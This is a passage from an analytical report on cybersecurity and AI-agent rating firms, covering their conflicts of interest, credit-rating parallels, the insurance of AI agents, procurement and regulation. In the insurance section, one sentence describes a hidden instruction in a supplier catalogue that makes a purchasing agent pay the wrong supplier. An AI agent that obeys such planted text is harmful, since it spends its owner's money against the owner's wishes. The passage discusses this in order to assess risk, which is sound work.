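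Users also like to find every company they look up. Moody's *Fortifying Risk Management with Advanced Cybersecurity Analytics* describes a Bitsight product for companies that Bitsight doesn't rate. It sorts more than 300 million organisations into over 600,000 groups by size, sector and location, at most about 500 per group on average, and gives each group one of five risk levels. This is a reasonable starting point, since size and industry predict breaches fairly well, but the risk level doesn't show how well a particular company protects itself.

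### What security raters sell

Bitsight told a court in 2023 that it had over 3,000 customers and collected data on 40 million organisations. It sells one product for monitoring suppliers and another for managing a company's own security. The second product adds the company's internal data to the outside scan. A company can therefore pay Bitsight for help with its security while other customers use Bitsight's rating to judge that company.

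Selling improvement tools to the companies it rates gives a rater a motive to be generous. A company that buys a tool and sees no change in its rating may cancel. The rater could keep that customer by giving more weight to the problems its tool helps to fix, without changing any individual score. This motive doesn't prove that any firm has done so.

According to Forrester, customers now use ratings mostly to manage suppliers, and much less to monitor themselves. That should make raters less dependent on the companies they grade. But raters also want to organise repairs, which adds a conflict of interest, because a firm that earns money from repairs has a reason to find more problems.

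### The "pay to play" charge

Critics say that ratings firms pressure companies to subscribe. SecurityScorecard replies in its post on rating myths that companies can dispute their ratings and get advice on reaching an A for free. In 2024 it said that over 60,000 organisations were helping to check its ratings, about 0.5% of the 12 million it rated. Most rated companies had therefore not used the offer.

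The reply answers the charge that a company must pay to have an error corrected, but not the subtler charge that the rating firm sells tools to meet a need it created. The same post tells companies that they probably have a score already and that it is in their "best interest to manage it". Once customers and insurers check a company's score, the company has good reason to watch it closely, and so to buy the firm's tools, even if no salesperson threatens it.

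Customers might also get better service. McKay and Valente (2021), in *The Forrester New Wave™*, quote a SecurityScorecard customer who called its response to requests to mark issues as repaired "outstanding". A rater could publish the median waiting time and the share of successful disputes separately for customers and non-customers, which would show whether companies that pay nothing get the same response.

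An outside reviewer could check whether a rater favours its customers by taking a sample of findings, removing the company names and recalculating the scores. If customers' published scores are higher than the recalculated ones and other companies' are not, the rater is favouring its customers. Comparing the average scores of customers and other companies would prove little, because companies that subscribe probably fix more problems.

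McKay and Valente also report that some people in the industry accuse raters of "playing God" because they judge disputes about their own work. They suggest an industry-wide ombudsman who would publish the outcomes. This would help with individual errors, but no company complains about a score that is too high, so an ombudsman who hears only disputes would never see those scores.

### Moody's stake in Bitsight

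Moody's, one of the largest credit rating companies, has invested in both of the best-known security raters. In 2017 it took a minority stake in SecurityScorecard (Moody's, 2017), whose funding round that year also included the investment arm of the insurer AXA. In 2021 it invested $250 million in Bitsight at a valuation of $2.4 billion, according to CRN's *BitSight Buys Startup VisibleRisk, Gets $250M From Moody's*. Moody's announced that the deal made it Bitsight's largest shareholder, with a minority stake.

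Moody's now includes Bitsight's ratings in five of its own risk products and uses Bitsight's data in the models it sells to insurers. Bitsight (2025) reported that its insurance business grew by 30% in the six months to July 2025, and partly credited its partnership with Moody's.

A company that pays Moody's to rate its debt could complain to Moody's about a bad Bitsight rating. There is no sign that this has happened, and Moody's, as a minority shareholder in Bitsight, may have no say over individual ratings. It seems a more likely problem that Moody's would have a financial reason to delay switching if a competitor's data predicted claims better than Bitsight's. Insurers could check for this by asking Moody's to test its models with several raters' data and publish the results.

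### Bitsight's lawsuit against Black Kite

Security raters compete for customers in ways that don't always reward accuracy. In September 2023 Bitsight sued Black Kite over five patents and Black Kite's advertising. According to Bloomberg Law's *BitSight Alleges Black Kite Ripped Off Cyber Risk Rating System* (2023), Bitsight accused Black Kite of falsely claiming to be better at assessing other companies' resistance to attack.

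The advertising claims in Bitsight's amended complaint were narrower and concerned a web page where Black Kite compared the two firms' features. Black Kite credited itself with 290 "controls" and Bitsight with 40, and said it could add a new supplier instantly while Bitsight took days. A control normally means a safeguard, but Bitsight complained that Black Kite's count included things like a company's registered domain names.

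In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Joun (2024) dismissed the patent claims. The judge held that collecting information, analysing it and reporting the result is an abstract idea, which no one can patent under American law, even when the information is gathered from outside and without permission. He let the advertising claims continue because whether the statements were false was a question of fact.

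No court answered that question. The two firms jointly ended the case in February 2025, with each paying its own costs and neither admitting liability, according to Patsnap's *BitSight v. NormShield*. Black Kite had also asked the patent office to review one of the patents. It filed a settlement agreement there and asked to keep it confidential, according to the docket in GreyB's *NormShield Inc. (d/b/a Black Kite Inc.) v. BitSight Technologies, Inc*.

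The ruling is mildly encouraging for new raters, although it doesn't bind other courts and the case settled before any appeal. The advertising is more instructive. The page promoted the number of controls, which buyers can compare at a glance, and how often either firm's findings were wrong was never a central issue in the lawsuit. A rater of AI agents will likewise be tempted to advertise the number of tests it runs, but it should advertise its measured precision and recall instead.

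### Credit ratings and shopping for a grade

Credit raters originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two firms' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

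After S&P changed its payment model in 1974, its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. S&P might have changed something else that year, but this pattern is hard to explain without the new payment model.

Issuers can also shop for a grade by approaching several raters and using only the most favourable result. This inflates grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose an agent doesn't deserve an A, but each of three raters has a 20% chance of giving it one by mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, the developer has a 49% chance of getting at least one A to advertise.

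In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found signs of ratings shopping in the complex securities that lost much of their value in the financial crisis. Securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had avoided the stricter agencies. This evidence is suggestive, since securities with a single rating may also have differed in other ways.

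Raters can also inflate grades to avoid losing business. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, an agency tended to raise its ratings beyond what its own model supported. Making issuers disclose every rating they requested would expose shopping for the highest rating, but not this kind of inflation.

Something close to ratings shopping has already happened with AI models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the platform before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results to make public. If 27 equally good variants have scores with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the top score will be about 20 points too high on average.

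Some of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models the Arena also ranks. The Arena's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models. Letting all developers do so would be fairer to them but wouldn't make the scores more accurate. Developers can reasonably test many variants and release the best, as long as the rater then scores that variant again using new votes and publishes how many variants were tested.

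### AI raters that sell the remedy

Several AI raters provide their grades for free and earn money from security products. Because bad grades help sell those products, these raters are biased toward harsh grades, while a rater paid by issuers is biased toward lenient ones.

In the post that called 67% of public MCP servers unsafe, PointGuard AI also recommends its own gateway, which sits between agents and servers and blocks dangerous requests. But half of the grade depends on factors other than security, such as the publisher's status, the licence and the number of downloads. A new server from an unknown volunteer could lose many points even if its code has no flaws.

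The post also says that a D or an F is a "direct signal" of exposure to attacks through malicious tool descriptions. But the security checks it lists cover vulnerable code, passwords left in the code and whether the project has a security policy, not the tool descriptions. The published method therefore doesn't support the headline, though many of these servers may well be unsafe.

PointGuard AI also says it helped define how RiskRubric evaluates MCP servers and that it plans to supply assessment data. The same company would then help write the criteria, provide evidence on whether servers meet them, and sell protection from those that don't. RiskRubric's operators must disclose when they grade their own products, but that rule doesn't cover a company that grades other people's servers and sells protection from them. Having several scanner companies contribute won't remove this conflict of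 interest if they all sell similar products.

The security company Adversa AI (2026) calls its AI Risk Quadrant the largest independent security assessment of AI agents. The assessment covers 100 agents and reports that 98% are critically vulnerable as supplied. Adversa AI sells attack testing and protection for agents in use, so it is independent of the agents' developers only if none of them are its customers. Even if none are, it benefits when people are alarmed about the security of agents.

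The 98% also depends on a broad definition, which Adversa AI bases on an agent's combined exposure to private data, untrusted content, and the ability to act on the outside world. The furniture maker's purchasing agent needs all three to do its job. The report classes 11% of the agents as both capable and well defended, so at least nine of the 100 must be both well defended and critically vulnerable. That is possible if their defences are off by default, but a buyer who reads only the headline would not know this.

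Adversa AI's method is open source, and outsiders from several standards and security organisations contributed to it or reviewed it. This makes errors easier to find, but the company still has an interest in choosing the most frightening figure for a press release.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and also arranges insurance for agents that meet it. Whether this is a conflict of interest depends on who pays the claims. A lax standard will cost AIUC money if it bears part of the losses, but if it earns a commission and another company bears the losses, it gains from every agent that passes. AIUC should therefore disclose how much of the risk it keeps.

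### Evaluators that depend on the laboratories

In January 2025 a dispute broke out over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could access most of the problems and solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with contributors.

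OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke this promise. Epoch AI held back some problems to check. In April, it measured about 10% for the public version of o3, but that was a different version from the one that scored 25%, and the two tests differed in other ways too. The secrecy was harmful even if OpenAI kept its promise, because readers of the 25% result could not take the funding into account.

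A rater can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. When it tested o3, it warned that it had only a short time to do so. A developer that dislikes a harsh report can offer less access next time, and the public may never learn why the next report is less thorough. Raters should publish both the access they requested and the access they got. They can also buy ordinary accounts to check that the public version of a model behaves like the version they tested early.

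### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sales and scoring staff | A salesperson promising a better grade | Pressure from managers who are responsible for both |
| A ban on advising rated parties | Selling repairs for problems the rater reported, then grading the result | Alarming grades that sell products to buyers |
| Random assignment of raters | Shopping, and leniency to win clients | Raters that are all equally careless |
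| Pooled fees | A rated party withholding money after a bad grade | Pressure from whoever controls the pool |
| Disclosure of revenue by source | Hidden dependence on a payer | The dependence itself |

The best evidence for random assignment and pooled fees comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a new system in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. Later, auditors were also paid more for accurate reports.

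Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the study can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without rechecks might have achieved much less.

A similar system could work for commercial agents. If developers paid $5,000 a year for each of 400 agents, the pool would have $2 million a year, and its managers could assign each agent at random to one of three raters. They could also have a second rater retest 10% of the agents each year and stop using raters whose grades often didn't match the retests. Neither developers nor raters should control the pool, since developers would want lenient raters and raters would want higher fees.

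Random assignment serves no purpose for a rater that grades every public MCP server without being asked, because nobody chooses the rater. Volunteers who maintain servers can't pay fees either. Registries and large companies that use the servers could pay into a separate pool, with donors covering part of the cost at first.

A strict ban on selling remedies would exclude many of the companies with the best scanners. A scheme like RiskRubric could let these companies supply findings but leave the criteria, grades and public announcements to people with no security product to sell. Those people should also recheck a sample of the findings by hand, because a scanner company could still exaggerate what it found.

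Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and every rater could start with it. A rater should publish what share of its income comes from each kind of payer, name any payer that provides more than 5%, and count free access and computing credits as income. If a rater gives the accounting-software firm's payment server an A, the furniture maker should be able to see on the same page whether that firm is one of the rater's customers.

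## Using grades in insurance and procurement

Even if the accounting-software firm that runs the furniture maker's payment server never buys a rating, a grade can affect what the firm pays for insurance and which customers will sign a contract with it.

### What an underwriter does with a score

An underwriter decides for an insurer whether to cover an applicant and at what price. Suppose the accounting-software firm applies for insurance against cyberattacks. The underwriter looks up its domain name and sees a grade of C and a finding that one of its remote-access servers runs old software. She might turn the firm down, pass the application to a specialist, charge more, or make the cover conditional on replacing the server within 30 days.

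Insurers can keep scanning their clients after the policies start. When someone discovers a flaw in a popular program, an insurer can see which clients seem to run it, warn them, and estimate how many claims a single attack could cause.

Hinton reports that some cyber insurers that use Black Kite's data set a minimum score for accepting a company, while others share Black Kite's reports with their clients. The insurers that use Bitsight's data write more than half of the world's cyber premiums, according to Marsh McLennan's paper. That share doesn't show how many applicants they refuse because of a rating, since an insurer could use the data only to set prices or send warnings.

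Scans appeal to insurers because they take minutes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated scans have let insurers cover more small companies, though insurers examine large companies with complex risks more closely. It also reports discounts of up to 25% for companies with excellent security, such as a second login check, tools that detect attacks on employees' computers, and reliable backups. A scan from outside can detect few of these measures, so it can alert an underwriter to neglect but can rarely justify the discount.

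An outside view also misses one of the most common ways attackers get in. In Hinton's *Attackers Are Logging In, Bitdefender Says* (2026), Richard De La Torre of the security company Bitdefender says that many attackers simply log in with stolen passwords. He lists several problems that only an inside view reveals, including weak internal settings and accounts with more access than they need. Bitdefender sells a tool that provides this view, and customers can share its reports with their insurers.

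The evidence that careful underwriting lowers insurers' losses is indirect. Trout and colleagues compare large American cyber insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%. The gap between them and the quarter with the highest ratios widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020, which they attribute to better underwriting and more help with security. But any group picked for its low losses will look skilful even if it was partly lucky, and the figures don't show how much of the difference came from scans rather than from everything else these insurers did.

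### Screening and monitoring suppliers

A buyer with hundreds of suppliers can use grades to decide which to review first. It should also consider what each supplier can access, since a D matters much more for the company that runs its payroll than for the one that maintains its office plants.

A contract can require a supplier to keep its score above a certain level, but this makes the supplier responsible for the rater's mistakes and for any change in the rater's formula. A better clause would require the supplier to respond to a confirmed serious finding within ten working days and repair it within 30, and let the buyer end the contract if the supplier does neither.

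Contract renewal is a good time to ask for evidence that no scan can provide. In August 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including many security suppliers, signed an open letter proposing to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. The letter set no targets or deadlines. Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, suggests that buyers ask the signatories for their own figures, such as the typical time to contain an attack and the share of fixes that failed on retesting.

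The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to assess a technology supplier before signing a contract and to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must also let the financial company monitor, inspect and audit the supplier. A rating that updates daily can help with the monitoring, but the act doesn't require one, and a good grade doesn't replace the other checks. A bank that rented an AI agent as an online service would normally have to check the agent's supplier in the same way.

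### Self-reported scores

The main alternative to an outside grade is to let suppliers grade themselves. American defence contractors assess themselves against 110 security controls in a government standard and report a score. The maximum is 110, and a contractor with many gaps can score below zero.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors. Their average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, the highest in five years. But only 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. Independent assessors were due to start checking contractors in November 2026, but the Trump administration suspended that plan in July.

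The survey took place in May, so the suspension can't explain the loss of confidence. Perhaps contractors looked harder at their own security as the outside assessments approached, and found gaps. If so, the doubts are a healthy sign, although the scores would still be too high. Contractors also have a reason to score themselves generously, since 52% feared losing contracts over non-compliance. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services to these contractors and benefits if they worry.

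Self-assessment covers things an outsider can't see, so buyers shouldn't abandon it. They can use a scan to test some of the answers. If a contractor reports that it repairs every serious flaw within 30 days, and a scan finds a year-old flaw on its public website, the buyer can ask why that flaw wasn't repaired. A clean scan wouldn't confirm the contractor's answer, because the scan may not reach most of the contractor's computers.

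### Refusal or review: a worked example

Suppose 50 of a buyer's 1,000 suppliers fall in Bitsight's worst band. The highest yearly incident rate consistent with Marsh McLennan's results for this band is about 11.3%. At that rate, about six of the 50 would have an incident within a year. At the more likely rate of 7%, only three or four would.

If the buyer refused all 50 suppliers in the worst band, most of its risk would remain. At the study's overall rate of 2.35%, the 1,000 suppliers would have about 24 incidents a year. At most 6 of these would happen at the refused suppliers, so at least 18 would happen at those the buyer kept.

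Refusing a supplier also costs money. In this invented comparison, replacing a supplier costs $20,000 and a closer review costs $2,000. The reviewer asks for proof of repairs and discards incorrect findings, and the buyer then replaces ten suppliers that have serious faults and won't fix them.

| | Refuse all 50 | Review all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $100,000 |
| Suppliers replaced | 50 | 10 |
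| Cost of replacing them | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |

The replacement suppliers will have incidents too, about one a year among 50 companies at the overall rate. Refusal therefore avoids at most four or five incidents, at a cost of more than $200,000 each. If the review prevents two incidents, it costs $150,000 per incident prevented. Refusing all of these suppliers would then prevent two or three more incidents for an extra $700,000, which makes sense only if an incident at one of them would cost the buyer about $280,000 or more. That could be true of a payroll provider, but many incidents at suppliers never harm their customers.

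Unlike a buyer, an insurer can charge for the extra risk. If the average claim costs $200,000, a company with an 11.3% chance of a claim costs the insurer an average of $22,600 a year, compared with $4,700 for a company with a 2.35% chance. The insurer can also use grades that are right only on average because it covers thousands of companies, but a company with a wrong grade bears the full cost of the mistake.

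### What a pass mark does

An insurer that uses a pass mark can treat nearly identical companies very differently. Suppose it requires a score of 700, and attribution errors and other noise move scores by about 20 points (one standard deviation). A company that deserves 710 has a 31% chance of scoring below 700, while one that deserves 760 has about a 0.1% chance. Nothing suggests that the risk jumps at 700, so the insurer should have a person review scores near the mark instead of rejecting them automatically.

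The harm grows when many insurers use the same rater. An applicant that one insurer turns away can normally try another, but if five insurers apply the same pass mark to the same score, one server wrongly attributed to the applicant can lead all five to refuse coverage.

Rejecting suppliers over a single finding can work even worse than requiring a minimum grade. Moody's examined about 9,500 organisations whose debt it rates and found that 60% had at least one unrepaired flaw that attackers are known to use, according to TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026). A buyer who refused every supplier with such a flaw would rule out most of this group. If the finding rested on version numbers, the buyer would also reject companies that had already repaired the flaw or, as Black Kite's Rapid Reset check showed, had switched off the feature it needs.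 Moody's also expects weak security to raise borrowing costs, which would give lenders a reason to look at the same evidence.

### Which policies cover AI agents

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for an AI agent's mistake without having priced that risk. This is known as "silent AI". Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies like these.

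Insurers have started to exclude harm from generative AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. One narrower form applies only to harms such as defamation, and another applies only to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work (Lyons, 2026; Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

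Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. If an engineer designs a ladder with help from an AI model and the ladder collapses, the insurer and the manufacturer could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. The definition covers any system that can create content or responses, so it applies equally to a chatbot that drafts advertisements and an agent that spends money.

It isn't clear how many policies now contain an exclusion. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have submitted, but an insurer can have a form approved and not use it. A lawyer who spoke to Jergler has seen more insurers apply and expects them to adopt the forms soon. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026), Lucas reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability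 policies and that most clients haven't checked their cover. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, though her company hopes to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. Cases are difficult when nobody breaks in and the agent uses access that its owner gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed isn't a cyber event.

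The furniture maker could easily be in that position. If a hidden sentence in a catalogue makes its agent pay the wrong supplier, nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. A general liability policy probably wouldn't help even without an exclusion, because the company lost its own money and didn't injure anyone else. The company should describe this case to its insurer and ask for a written answer before letting the agent make payments. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split and has no clear standard yet.

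### Specialist cover

Several companies now sell cover that explicitly names AI. In April, Cowbell launched a cyber policy that includes AI cover, with limits of up to $10 million, for companies with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion (Cowbell, 2026). In November it added a separate liability policy for smaller companies that use AI agents (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The insurer CFC has added AI cover to its existing policy for intellectual property disputes (Recamara, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, 2026). Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL offer cover for problems such as false output or a model that performs worse than promised.

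The start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer with that access would learn more about an agent than any outside rater could.

Trout and colleagues put the largest limits for specialist policies at $50 million, far below what the biggest users of agents will need. They also describe the policies as expensive and often narrow.

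### What evidence insurers need

AIUC is the clearest example of test results being used to insure agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to base prices on how safe an agent proved to be in an audit, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy based on AIUC's standard. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC has an interest in both the certificate and the insurance, so its example doesn't show that other insurers would accept the same evidence.

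Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, set out what they think an underwriter should ask. A public grade answers few of their questions:

| Question | What a public grade can show | What the furniture maker can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent act, or only recommend? | What it could do in the rater's set-up | A list of its actual permissions |
| When does a person step in? | Usually nothing | The $2,000 rule, and a record of payments that staff rejected |
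| How often does it fail at normal work? | Results on the rater's tasks | Results from orders placed with a copy of the agent |
| How badly can an attacker make it fail? | How well the model or component resists attacks | An attack test on a copy of the whole agent |
| Who is responsible for it? | Nothing | A named employee, a plan for incidents, and logs |

The logs also matter after a loss. Li, an actuary, identifies thin records and behaviour that varies from run to run as the main obstacles to setting a price. Both also complicate claims. For example, a policy might exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. Without a record of the model version, the prompts and the tool calls, nobody can tell whether the model or the furniture maker's own settings caused a bad payment.

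Insurers also have to consider how many clients depend on the same component. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once. To find every affected client, an insurer needs a record of the model version and tool servers that each insured agent uses, because the agent's grade doesn't identify them.

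### From test results to a price

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose the purchasing agent places 20,000 orders a year (exposure), makes a bad payment once in 10,000 orders (probability) and loses $1,000 each time (severity). The expected loss is $2,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.9 because the agent keeps full logs, by 1 for an ordinary sector, and by 1.25 because many clients use the same model. That gives $2,250, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to $2,500.

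The failure rate is the hardest number to measure. Even if the agent passed 5,000 realistic test orders without a bad payment, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,700, which would raise the premium sixfold to about $15,000. Simulated attacks are deliberately harder than normal orders, so they can't show how often the agent fails in a normal week. They are more useful for estimating how bad a failure could get.

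A letter grade could enter the formula only as a rough adjustment for the type of system. Trout and colleagues would like insurers to have something better, such as the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supplies. Property insurers charge less where the score is higher. Insurers would need evidence that an AI grade predicts claims before they could use it to set premiums in the same way.

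### Buying AI agents

As of December 2026, no public tender or purchasing rule appears to require a minimum grade for an AI agent. In July, Trout and colleagues were still recommending that governments consider recognising private AI standards in their purchasing requirements. Registries come closest to an automatic rule. For example, skills.sh hides skills that its scanners classify as malicious.

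Private buyers are starting to see certificates for AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises them to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC's standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller chooses what to submit. A seller could have an agent certified that drafts payments, then offer a version that releases them. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

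The first public body to require an AI grade in a tender should avoid naming a single rater. A city that wants an agent to answer residents' questions about rubbish collection could ask every bidder for test results on 500 such questions, and accept a report from any rater that tested the version being offered. If the city required an A from one particular rater, a bidder that the rater had graded wrongly would have to win a dispute before the deadline.

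### Rules for acting on a grade

A buyer or insurer should treat a low grade as a reason to look more closely, not as a decision, unless the rater has confirmed malware. If a rater has confirmed malware in the catalogue server, for example, the furniture maker should disconnect the server before investigating.

The grade also has to match the intended use. If the payment server has a D only because its code is private, the grade is little evidence of whether the server pays the right supplier. If it has an A from a test in which it could only draft payments, the furniture maker needs a new test before letting it release money. The record behind the grade should show the version, the permissions and the expiry date, and a buyer should disregard a grade that has no such record.

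Before refusing an applicant or supplier because of a grade, an insurer or buyer should find a second source that relies on different evidence. Two raters that both use version numbers can make the same mistake. A supplier's proof of a repair, a recent audit or a test on a copy of the system would be more useful than another letter grade.

Buyers and insurers should tell the rated party about the problem before they make a decision. When a lender rejects someone because of a credit report, American law already requires it to tell them and to name the agency that supplied the report. Buyers and insurers could voluntarily do the same, and also send the findings and allow 14 days for a reply. The accounting-software firm could then get the rater to correct a mistake instead of continuing to lose customers without knowing why.

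Insurers should also report what happens after they cover an agent. Trout and colleagues describe how malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists responded to the rising premiums of the 1970s by pooling confidential claims and using them to improve safety guidance. Anaesthetists who adopted the guidance paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training probably also contributed.

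Insurers that cover AI agents could send a record of every policy, including those without claims, to the university that holds a rater's deposited grades. The university could then give raters the claim rate for each grade without naming any client.

An insurer that turns away every agent with an F will have no data on whether those agents cause more losses. It could collect that data cheaply by accepting one in 20 of them at random, with a limit of $50,000 on each policy and a ban on unsupervised payments. It should apply the same limit and ban to some agents with better grades, so that different policy terms don't distort the comparison.

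## Supervising the rater and assigning liability

A rater can promise everything recommended so far, from hand-checked error rates to a seven-day limit on disputes, and then drop it all when money runs short. The consequences depend on who supervises the rater and who can sue it.

### Enforcing the 2017 principles

Nobody is named to enforce the 2017 principles, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sets no penalty for breaking them, so a rater could ignore every dispute and stay on the Chamber's list of supporters. The Chamber also says that support for the principles isn't an endorsement of any company or method.

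American consumer law offers an indirect sanction. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that advertises a standard and doesn't meet it, as it has done with companies that falsely claimed to follow privacy codes. It doesn't appear to have used this power against a security rater, and the power wouldn't apply to a rater that never claimed to follow a standard.

Some signatories have published their own evidence. SecurityScorecard explains how it meets each principle, and it hired outside security testers to check a sample of its scorecards. They found that it had attributed 94% of internet addresses and 100% of domain name records to the right company. At 94%, about three of every 50 addresses on a company's scorecard would belong to someone else. SecurityScorecard doesn't give the sample size, the date or the testers' names, and the figures don't cover addresses it missed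 or findings that were wrong. SecurityScorecard discloses more than most raters, but it chose what to measure, who measured it and what to publish.

### Credit rating agencies after Dodd-Frank

Credit raters gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, much more power over credit raters. A firm can still publish credit ratings without registering with the SEC, but under state insurance rules and for many investors, only ratings from registered firms count. To register, a new firm normally needs statements from ten large investors that have used its ratings for at least three years.

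A registered rater must keep its sales staff out of rating decisions and publish how its past grades performed. If an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped to rate, the rater must review the analyst's work on that rating for bias. SEC staff inspect every registered rater each year and publish a summary, usually without naming the firm behind each problem. The SEC can fine a rater or suspend or revoke its registration, but it cannot legally regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

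Dodd-Frank also required raters to disclose "significant errors" in their methods. Insurance Journal reported in August 2011 that Standard & Poor's (S&P) had objected in a letter that the SEC would be substituting its judgement for the rater's if it defined the term. Three days before the letter, the US Treasury had accused S&P of a $2 trillion mistake in the calculations behind its downgrade of American government debt. S&P denied the error, though it had switched to another economic scenario after talking to the Treasury. Barbara Roper of the Consumer Federation of America said S&P and its peers had "an error denial policy".

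The final rule of 2014 kept the duty to disclose significant errors but didn't define the term. S&P was right that a regulator shouldn't decide which opinion of a borrower is correct. But a wrong number in a formula isn't an opinion, and a rater can define a significant error in advance without losing independence. A rater of AI agents could define it as "any mistake in a rule or formula that changes at least one letter grade". SpiderRating's two faulty scanner rules, which changed 16 grades, would have met this definition.

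Supervision has caught failures at credit rating agencies. In 2015 S&P paid the SEC $58 million and accepted a one-year ban from rating one kind of commercial mortgage security, because it had misdescribed its methods. In 2018 Moody's paid $15 million over poor controls on the models it used for mortgage securities. It had corrected more than 650 ratings, partly because of errors in those models.

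It is less clear that the ratings became more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act. Afterwards, raters gave lower grades and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers think the raters were protecting their reputations. The act also did not open up the market. Only about ten firms are registered, and the three largest still account for roughly 95% of ratings.

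### European rules for ESG ratings

ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, often without the companies' consent. ESG raters disagree with one another, as security raters do. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found an average correlation of only 0.54 between six raters' scores.

An EU regulation on ESG ratings began to apply on 2 July 2026. A firm that sells these ratings in the EU now needs authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, which can inspect it and fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover. The firm has to publish its methods, give a company the chance to point out factual errors before first rating it, and run a complaints procedure. It can't sell consulting, audits or credit ratings from the same legal entity, although a sister company can. ESMA may not interfere with the raters' methods, so the raters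 will probably keep disagreeing.

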